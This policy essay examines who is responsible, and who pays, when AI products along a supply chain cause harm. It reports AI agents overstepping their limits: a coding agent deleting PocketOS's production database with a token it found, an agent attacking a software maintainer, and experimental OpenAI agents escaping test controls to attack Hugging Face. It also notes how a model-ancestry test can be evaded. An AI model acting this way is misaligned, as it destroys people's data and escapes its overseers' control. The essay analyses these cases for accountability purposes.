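Assessing risk properly requires knowing both how a model was made and how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no firm knows enough about both, or controls enough of both, to assess the risks reliably. Firms also struggle to keep the right records because they don't know who will later ask them for an explanation.

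System prompts can make responsibility hard to trace because the provider, the application developer and the deployer may each add standing instructions to the same model. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation can see only the instructions it added. For example, a hiring-software firm might tell the model to value recent experience, while an employer uses a settings page to ask for "energetic" candidates. Each instruction might look harmless to its author, but together they might push older applicants down the list.

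Firms can take steps to see somewhat further along the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks do, and that firms track data as it moves along the chain. They concede that customer checks and monitoring reveal only a step or two of the chain. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how far firms can see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that researchers had still documented relatively few of the relationships between firms in these chains.

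### How developers see their own part

Developers who could see more of the supply chain might still think a problem was somebody else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who built AI systems or components in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought others in the chain should deal with it.

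Developers' views of who was responsible depended on where they worked. One who developed general methods compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes. A customer might turn the pipes into gun barrels, but, the developer said, "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the components, which others had written, or for biased translations. The engineer thought the client who deployed the service should deal with those. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was closer to the users, but was glad that programme managers acted as a "buffer".

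Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also makes it seem normal not to know what happens outside one's own part. Growth had a similar effect, as participants who knew their current customers expected to lose track of them once they had thousands.

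At least one developer did consider the people her software would affect. A client wanted software to track garment workers' movements, and she had watched videos of the workers, whose shifts ran from six in the morning to nine at night. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Seeing the people affected seems to have made a difference here.

The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, and Widder and Nafus found participants partly through their own contacts. The interviews show how some developers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a newer study based on interviews with 35 IBM developers who were building agents on foundation models, suggests that the attitude has survived. Fifteen of them described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what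 they saw as their role. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness that the team owning the tool did not consider a priority to fix.

The IBM developers also disagreed about users' responsibility. One called the agent "just a tool" and said that if it worked badly, the office worker was to blame. Another said that a company wouldn't want to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. All 35 worked for the same company, where a common manager could in principle settle such questions. Separate firms have no such manager, so they will probably find these questions harder to settle.

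Other developers accept the responsibility but can't fully meet it. The education companies interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) all knew that language models could produce biased or false material and were trying to prevent it. Most admitted that they couldn't guarantee their measures would work.

### Model updates and unrepeatable outputs

To find out why the tool rejected the 58-year-old, an investigator would want to run the same CV through the same system again, but that may be impossible. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that hosts update or replace their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, there may be no way to tell which configuration produced a disputed result.

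A version record stores the exact model version, instructions and settings alongside each output. If the host offers dated versions, the developer can also stay on one until it has tested the next. Once the provider withdraws the old version, the record still identifies it, but outsiders can no longer run it. Keeping up with new versions is also expensive. Some of the education companies in *Don't Forget the Teachers* had ruled out fine-tuning because they lacked the time and money to repeat it after every update.

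Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose words partly at random. An investigator can account for this by repeating the test many times. Suppose the tool rejects the applicant's CV in 120 of 200 runs, but in only 60 of 200 with a later graduation date and no other change. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

The test shows that the tool treats older applicants worse, but it can't show that age decided this particular rejection, since the tool would have rejected the same CV 30% of the time anyway. Roughly half of such rejections are due to the date, but nobody can tell which ones.

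Developers can also make their products more predictable. Eight of the IBM developers raised concerns about reproducibility, and fifteen had restricted how freely their agents could adapt. One had replaced an agent with a "predefined workflow". Such limits make faults easier to trace, but they remove some of the flexibility people buy agents for.

### Records held by other firms

The evidence about a decision may be spread across the chain. The employer has the ranking and the recruiter's decision. The hiring firm has its instructions to the model and the score needed for the shortlist. The host has the model version, and the provider has the training records. According to Jankov and Piernot, firms that build AI services into their products often log inputs and outputs, but not the instructions, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result.

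The firms could attach a common reference number to each request, keep their records for an agreed period and promise by contract to produce them after a complaint. An investigator could then combine the records. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a broader proposal called reviewability, under which firms would record relevant information throughout the process, including why people decided to use an algorithm at all. That would help when a person made the mistake, such as choosing a general model for a task that nobody had tested it on.

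Such records contain personal data, cost money to store and may incriminate the firm that keeps them. A firm that expects a lawsuit would rather not have them, so voluntary record-keeping will probably be weakest where records are most needed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that poor records create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another. The EU's logging duties for high-risk products should help with hiring tools once the duties apply, but they won't cover the security agent.

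A component inventory helps with the simpler task of identifying which products contain a faulty part. It is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. Software companies already use such lists to find products affected by a newly discovered security weakness. An inventory for an AI product would add the foundation model, the training and fine-tuning data, and any outside services. If a provider announced that one version of its model marked down older applicants, the hiring firm could check within minutes whether it used that version.

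An inventory will be incomplete if suppliers withhold information. If the host doesn't say which model its service uses, the hiring firm can't list it. Entries can also be wrong, as FoloToy's claim to use an OpenAI model may have been. An inventory also doesn't show whether a component caused a particular harm.

### Suppliers that join while the product runs

A list of suppliers drawn up before release also misses any that the product finds later. Cobbe and colleagues note that the full set of firms in a chain may become clear only after the chain has produced its result. Agents make this more common because they can choose services as they run. The developer can have the agent record every service it contacts, which creates a new list for each run. But the firms providing those services may not know whose agent is contacting them.

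*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had accounts on several websites under an identity that could pass for human. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person who ran it.

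An agent identifier is meant to prevent this. Each agent would carry a credential linking it to a registered operator and present it whenever it contacted a website or service. A cryptographic signature would make the credential hard to forge. The website or service could then report a problem to the registry without knowing the operator's name, much as a witness can report a car's number plate.

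Identifiers are still far from a working system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that today's agents lack verifiable identity and reliable authentication. Anyone who runs open-source software can leave out the identifier, so the scheme would work only if important websites refused unidentified agents. That would also shut out people who have good reasons to remain anonymous.

Nguyen and colleagues use the OpenClaw case to argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They drew up 20 conditions from earlier research and 27 expert interviews, and found 17 of them in this case. But they accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. People can fix a missing identifier, but not the fact that a court can't punish software.

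### Models of unknown ancestry

The hiring firm may download a fine-tuned model whose uploader didn't say which earlier model it came from. An ancestry test can often identify the parent by comparing parameters. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so if two models started separately, their parameters in matching positions should be almost unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy's parameters stay close to its parent's.

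Suppose a tester compares a million parameters from each of two models. If the models are unrelated, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001 (one divided by the square root of a million). A correlation of 0.9 would leave no real doubt that one model came from the other or that both came from a common ancestor.

This simple test works for ordinary fine-tuned copies but is easy to defeat. Someone can reorder a model's internal units, along with their connections, which changes the positions of its parameters but not its answers. A better test first matches units that react alike to the same inputs and then compares them. Very heavy retraining can still hide that one model was derived from the other. The test also needs both models' parameters. If the suspected copy runs on its owner's machines, outsiders can compare only its answers, and two models may answer alike because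 both learned from a third.

Once investigators know the parent model, they can test it for the same problem, although its identity alone doesn't show who is at fault. If the parent also marks down older applicants, the later developer probably inherited the problem. Otherwise, a later change probably introduced it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted them in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

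By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The company hadn't realised that the token also allowed deletions, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* Railway's interface did not prompt for confirmation.

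PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost access to reservations. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reported that Railway later restored the missing data from off-site backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

| Party | What it controlled | How it might have prevented the loss |
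|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model provider | The model's training | Train the model to stop and ask before deleting anything |
| Cursor, the application developer | The agent's tools and approval steps | Require a person to approve deletions |
| Railway, the infrastructure provider | What tokens could do, deletion checks and where it kept backups | Limit the token, ask for confirmation or keep recent backups elsewhere |
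| PocketOS, the deployer | Its use of the agent, the files within the agent's reach and its own copies | Store the token out of reach or keep a recent copy elsewhere |
| Car rental businesses | Their choice of software | Almost nothing |

Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS all helped to cause the loss of the database, and any one of them could have prevented it by blocking the deletion. They differed more in what they knew. Railway knew what its tokens could do, but PocketOS apparently did not. Anthropic and Cursor knew that agents can make destructive mistakes, but had no reason to know about this token.

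The public record doesn't make clear whether PocketOS chose to give the agent access to the live system. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* puts part of the blame on a decision to grant that access, which would mean PocketOS knowingly took the risk. In Crane's version, PocketOS made no such decision and the agent found its own way in. That would make the company careless with a token whose power it didn't understand. Most of the details come from Crane, who had an obvious interest in the second version.

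The reason for the agent's action is even less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of details reported by the chatbot. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. Rerunning the same task many times in a copy of the system would provide better evidence, because it would show how often the agent deletes the volume and which safeguards stop it.

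Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while many people online blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). But Anthropic, Cursor and Railway could each have prevented the loss too, so it wasn't entirely Crane's fault. There is a fairly strong argument for asking the most of Railway, because it knew how powerful its tokens were and because a confirmation step would have protected all its customers, including those whose own staff made a mistake.

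### Whether responsibility should follow control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, that each firm should answer for the choices it controlled. Drupal's developers are responsible for how they handle a reported security weakness, but not for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with their software. Under this rule, AI model developers would answer for testing and release, model hubs for accurate information about where a model came from, product builders for permissions and approval steps, and users for deliberate misuse.

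The rule is useful because it places duties on firms that can carry them out. Other writers would concentrate responsibility more. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers the agent, acting for its designer, the "clear focal point" because it accepts the model's suggestions and activates the tools. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. The two views are compatible because the experts were judging who should deal with broad risks, not who was at fault in one incident. For example, Anthropic may have more responsibility than Cursor for what models can do in general, but less for whether a particular product asks for confirmation before deleting a database.

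One objection to Buytaert's rule is that it does not say how to divide responsibility among firms that share control, such as the four that could each have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Duties do not need to be divided, because Cursor's duty to ask for approval does not reduce Railway's duty to limit its tokens. Only the money owed has to be divided, and courts have their own ways of doing that. EU data protection law already works somewhat like this. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the EU's highest court has held several firms responsible for one chain of data processing, but generally not for stages they did not influence.

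Sharing responsibility can still weaken each firm's sense of duty, and it affects how outsiders judge the firms. In the experiments on blame, adding a developer to the story led participants to blame the human user less, but hardly changed how much they blamed the AI. A firm in trouble therefore has something to gain by drawing attention to others.

A more serious objection is that firms can structure their work so that they lack control over it. In Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI supply chain* (2026), Widder compared AI companies to Nike, which responded to criticism of child labour by saying it told its contractors not to use any. The public didn't accept this because Nike had chosen the contractors.

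AI companies can do something similar through their terms. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at any time but disclaim responsibility for the results of its use. Many also call themselves data "processors", the legal term for a firm that only follows its customer's instructions, even though they largely determine how the service works. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of coding assistants leave developers responsible for checking the assistants' output, even as the assistants do more of the work alone.

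Regulators can still apply the rule despite this objection if they look at what a firm actually controlled, as the EU's highest court does in data protection cases, and treat the decision to give up control as something the firm controlled. A provider that publishes a model's parameters can't later stop people from misusing it, but it controlled the release. Buytaert accepts this, and would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

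Firms can also give somebody control in name only. Nguyen and colleagues use the term nominal responsibility for cases where a person is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. Even a person with that authority may lack the understanding to use it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, concludes that leaving the final approval to users does not make them meaningfully responsible, because they may be unable to judge the code. The recruiter with two hundred rankings to review is in much the same position. An approval step should count as control only if the person has the time, information and authority to reject the output.

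Responsibility is hardest to trace when one firm has the knowledge and another has the control. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses AI may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. Its suppliers may keep the information secret, the suppliers may not know of the risk themselves, or the risk may arise only when several components work together. In regulated fields, they would leave the firm using the AI primarily responsible, but also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal does not appear to favour the company, since it would extend regulation to firms like Microsoft.

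Each of the three reasons calls for a different remedy. A supplier that keeps a known risk secret should answer for withholding it. In the hiring example, the host couldn't retrain the model, but it could have forwarded the complaint. If a supplier doesn't know about a fault in its own component, its responsibility depends on whether it should have tested for it. If the fault appears only in the finished product, the application developer is usually the first firm able to find it, because it is the first to have all the parts together. The hiring firm can test pairs of CVs without knowing how the provider trained the model.

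The security company has less excuse than the hiring firm, because it can see every step its agent takes and can stop the agent at any time. But it may not know that the model tends to go beyond its instructions when a task gets difficult. If the provider has seen this in its own tests, the provider should warn the company, and once warned, the company should not let the agent attack a network unsupervised.

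## Who pays for harm

Someone bears the loss from an accident even if investigators never fully explain it. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else, can extend safety duties along the AI value chain without anyone listing them in advance. To make the security company check its targets, a regulator would have to think of that precaution and write it into a rule. A company that expects to pay for attacks on the wrong network has a reason to look for precautions itself, including some the regulator would have missed. But this works only if victims can win in court and the company has enough money to pay them.

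### How the law assigns a loss

A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes foreseeable harm. If the security agent attacked a neighbouring business, that business could argue that a careful company would have confirmed who owned each address. Foreseeability is often the difficult part. Reed and colleagues cite Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that courts ask whether a firm could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Their view seems right for the security company, since anyone selling an agent that breaks into networks can foresee that it might break into the wrong one.

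Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

When several firms are liable for the same harm, shared liability means each owes only its own part of the loss. Under joint liability (in full, "joint and several"), the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. A firm that pays more than its part then has a right of recourse to recover the excess from the others.

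Courts are still working out how these rules apply to AI. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, which sells AI screening software, as the employer's agent. On that theory, a rejected applicant could sue Workday as well as the employer. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

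### A loss far beyond the developer's assets

Suppose the security company has $2 million in assets. Its agent attacks a neighbouring business by mistake and causes $50 million in losses. A court finds the company 70% responsible because it didn't check the address, and the model provider 30% responsible because the provider knew that the model sometimes exceeded its instructions and didn't warn anyone.

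Suppose also that such an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Checking every address would cost $20,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. The last column shows how much the check would reduce the two firms' combined expected payments.

| Rule | Security company pays | Provider pays | Neighbour bears | Yearly saving to the two firms from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
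| Only the security company is liable | $2 million | Nothing | $48 million | $1,800 |
| Shared liability | $2 million | $15 million | $33 million | $15,300 |
| Joint liability | $2 million | $48 million | Nothing | $45,000 |

The check is worth doing because it costs $20,000 and prevents an expected loss of $45,000 a year. But the security company can't lose more than the $2 million it has, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof, so the check saves it only $1,800 a year. If it alone is liable, it has no financial reason to do the check. Even if the two firms share liability, the check costs more than they would save together.

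Under joint liability, the check would save the provider $43,200 a year, so the provider would gain by paying for it or making it a condition of access. After an accident, the provider would have a right to recover $33 million from the security company, but the company would already be bankrupt. Joint liability therefore moves the risk of the company's bankruptcy from the neighbour to the provider, which can act to reduce that risk.

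### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance

A disclaimer is a contract term in which a firm denies responsibility for certain losses. The provider's terms might stop the security company from suing it, but they generally can't take away the neighbour's claim, because the neighbour never agreed to them. Disclaimers mostly affect how the firms divide the loss between themselves afterwards. If the security company had $100 million and paid the neighbour the full $50 million, it could normally recover $15 million from the provider. If it had validly waived that right, it would bear the whole $50 million.

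An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another firm for its losses. Indemnities from small customers protect a provider against small accidents but not large ones. Suppose the security company had promised to indemnify the provider for everything. On a $1 million claim, the company could afford to reimburse the provider's $300,000 share. On the $50 million claim, the indemnity would increase the bankrupt company's debt to the provider from $33 million to $48 million, and the provider would collect none of it.

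Insurance increases the amount the victim can collect. With a $20 million policy, the security company and its insurer could pay $22 million. The neighbour would then bear $28 million if only the company were liable, or $13 million under shared liability. Under joint liability, the provider would pay $28 million instead of $48 million. If the policy covered $33 million, the company and its insurer could pay the company's full 70% share, and shared and joint liability would give the same result. The provider would pay $15 million and the neighbour would bear nothing.

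Insurance can also make a firm careless, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. The insurer can prevent this by charging less to firms that take precautions. The address check would reduce the expected payout on the $33 million policy by $29,700 a year, so the insurer could offer a discount larger than the $20,000 cost of the check. To set that price, it would need to know how often agents make mistakes, and firms don't report many of these incidents. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for agents could discourage their use if firms have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They are promoting their own technical system for doing so, but the problem would exist even without that system.

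### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU will soon apply strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules will continue to cover older products. But an older product counts as new once it is substantially modified, even if the change comes through a software update or an AI system's continued learning, so a chatbot released in 2025 could still come under the new rules.

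The Directive defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It treats software developers, including providers of AI systems under the AI Act, as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after sale and its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

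If a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can claim from the component's maker as well as the product's. A component can be intangible, and digital services count if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. This probably covers a foundation model, whether the application developer downloads it or uses it through the provider's interface. The model provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the application developer's instructions.

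A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law decides which changes are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change counts if it meets two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
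- It creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

Unlike the Commission's one-third threshold for modified models, this test doesn't depend on computing power, so fine-tuning that uses little of it could qualify if it removes a model's refusals. The modifier isn't liable if it proves that the defect was in a part its modification didn't affect. The original manufacturer keeps "control" over changes it authorises or consents to. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service might therefore remain liable for the modified model, though courts have yet to decide this.

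The Directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

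Under the Directive, firms liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and no contract can limit what they owe the victim. A firm that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law. A customer that builds a small supplier's software into its own product can validly agree to waive that recourse against the supplier. The Directive does not assure a large model provider that the same waiver from a small application developer would be valid.

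Under the Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence for some kinds of product. The Directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. If a toy company builds an open-source model supplied this way into a toy, the toy company alone is liable for the model's defects.

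Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. They can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for any data used for work. In the table, each product is assumed to be defective and to have caused the harm.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A talking toy tells a child how to light matches, and the child is burned | Yes | Personal injury |
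| The hiring tool rejects an applicant because of age | No | Discrimination alone doesn't count |
| The security agent wipes a neighbouring company's server | No | The victim is a company |
| The security agent shuts down hospital equipment and a patient is injured | Yes | Personal injury |
| A coding agent deletes a company's customer database, as at PocketOS | No | The victim is a company and the data is for business |

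Victims in cases that the new strict liability doesn't cover can still rely on employment, contract or negligence law, among others. But strict liability will give the hiring firm almost no reason to test for bias, and it will matter to the security company mainly because of the risk of physical injury or damage to private property.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove that somebody was at fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the harm. It might have helped the rejected applicant, whose claim falls outside the Product Liability Directive.

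The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025.

A year later, agents that had escaped from tests revived the debate. On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and wanted the law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

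Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission, saying it had supported the directive but national governments were reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. The centre-right is also divided. Axel Voss, a German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, wants liability requirements as part of an international inspection system.

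Benifei and van Sparrentak have identified real gaps. A fine on the hiring firm wouldn't compensate the rejected applicant. The Product Liability Directive generally excuses a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so it may not cover an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory. Bringing back the 2022 text would help victims prove fault, but it wouldn't make a careful company pay for an accident.

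### Google and the Character.AI case

A US lawsuit over a chatbot came close to deciding when a supplier is liable for a customer's product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She also sued Google, where Character Technologies' founders had worked, alleging that it had contributed money, staff, computing infrastructure and AI technology.

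Google argued that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing.

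At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway's ruling didn't establish that Google had done anything wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided the question. The ruling gives some support to claims against model providers that work closely with a customer. It is less useful against a provider that sells the same access to thousands of firms and takes no part in building their products.

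### People of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over harm that involved no application developer. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets.

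OpenAI accepts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, but says nobody had instructed them to target the company. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to Bonta's office that there had been more than 80.

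Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. The law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires him to prove that OpenAI sold a defective product, so both are suitable for accidents during development.

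He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and return improperly obtained money. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more than the penalties.

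OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. The case is at its opening stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

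In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks while marketing it to the public, including children. Florida's case concerns a finished product, so it is closer to an application developer's situation.

### American proposals to narrow or widen liability

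Some federal proposals would protect developers from claims over what others do with their models. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products at work, provided that the developers publish specified information about their models and keep it current. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress went further and would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

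The RISE Act would give professionals better information. But a doctor who reads about a model's weaknesses can't retrain it, and the developer would have less reason to do so. The White House proposal is easier to defend when a customer deliberately commits a crime that the provider couldn't have detected than when the provider ignored repeated warnings about that customer.

The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failures. A deployer that substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it could be liable as a developer. The bill would also restrict contract terms that developers use to limit their liability.

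OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested holding companies liable if their models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. OpenAI has also asked governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users "to secure the systems they control". The two ideas could work together, since security duties would define what each firm must do before harm occurs, and liability would give the provider a reason to do more than the minimum.

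### Whether the provider should pay

A long-standing idea in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is often the model provider. Suppose a fault in a model affects 1,000 products. The provider could fix it once for $1 million, while the application developers would each spend $10,000 on filters, for a total of $10 million. If the developers alone were liable, they would spend ten times as much as necessary, assuming they noticed the fault.

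Porcaro (2026) argues for going beyond product liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. American law already imposes strict liability for some activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates to digital infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove negligence or a defect.

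The main objection is that providers can't foresee every use of their models. Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole burden on one firm, whether the provider or the often smaller and less capable firm that adapts its model, makes that firm liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Which firm can prevent the harm at the lowest cost also depends on the fault. For example, only the security company can conveniently check who owns each address.

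Providers might respond to liability by refusing customers. Suppose the provider earns $30,000 a year in profit from the security company. Under joint liability, its expected cost is $48,000 without the address check, so it would drop the company. With the check, the cost falls to $4,800 and it would keep the company. If investigating the hiring firm costs $5,000 and the provider earns $1,000 a year from it, the provider may ban hiring tools, even though most of them would have done no serious harm.

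Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Both effects are plausible. The provider of an open-weight model can't require an address check or an insurance policy from people it doesn't know. A provider that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to build the products itself, since it would then control the precautions and keep all the revenue.

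These costs are a good reason not to make providers liable for everything their customers do, but a weaker reason to exempt them from liability. A provider can warn customers about known faults in its model without foreseeing how they will use it, and it should pay for the resulting harm if it doesn't. Making the provider jointly liable for the customer's mistakes as well makes most sense where it knowingly supplies a dangerous ability, such as when it relaxes its safeguards for a security company. It is desirable to restrict access somewhat in such cases, and the provider can require these few customers to carry insurance. For the hiring firm, it is better to hold the firm and the employer liable for the firm's own mistakes, and the provider liable for faults in the model.

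No version of liability works well for the largest catastrophes. If a provider worth $500 billion contributed to an attack that caused $5 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth of the loss, and no insurer could cover the rest. The provider would have no financial reason to guard against losses beyond its own value, just as the security company had none beyond $2 million. For harm on that scale, governments have to require precautions beforehand.
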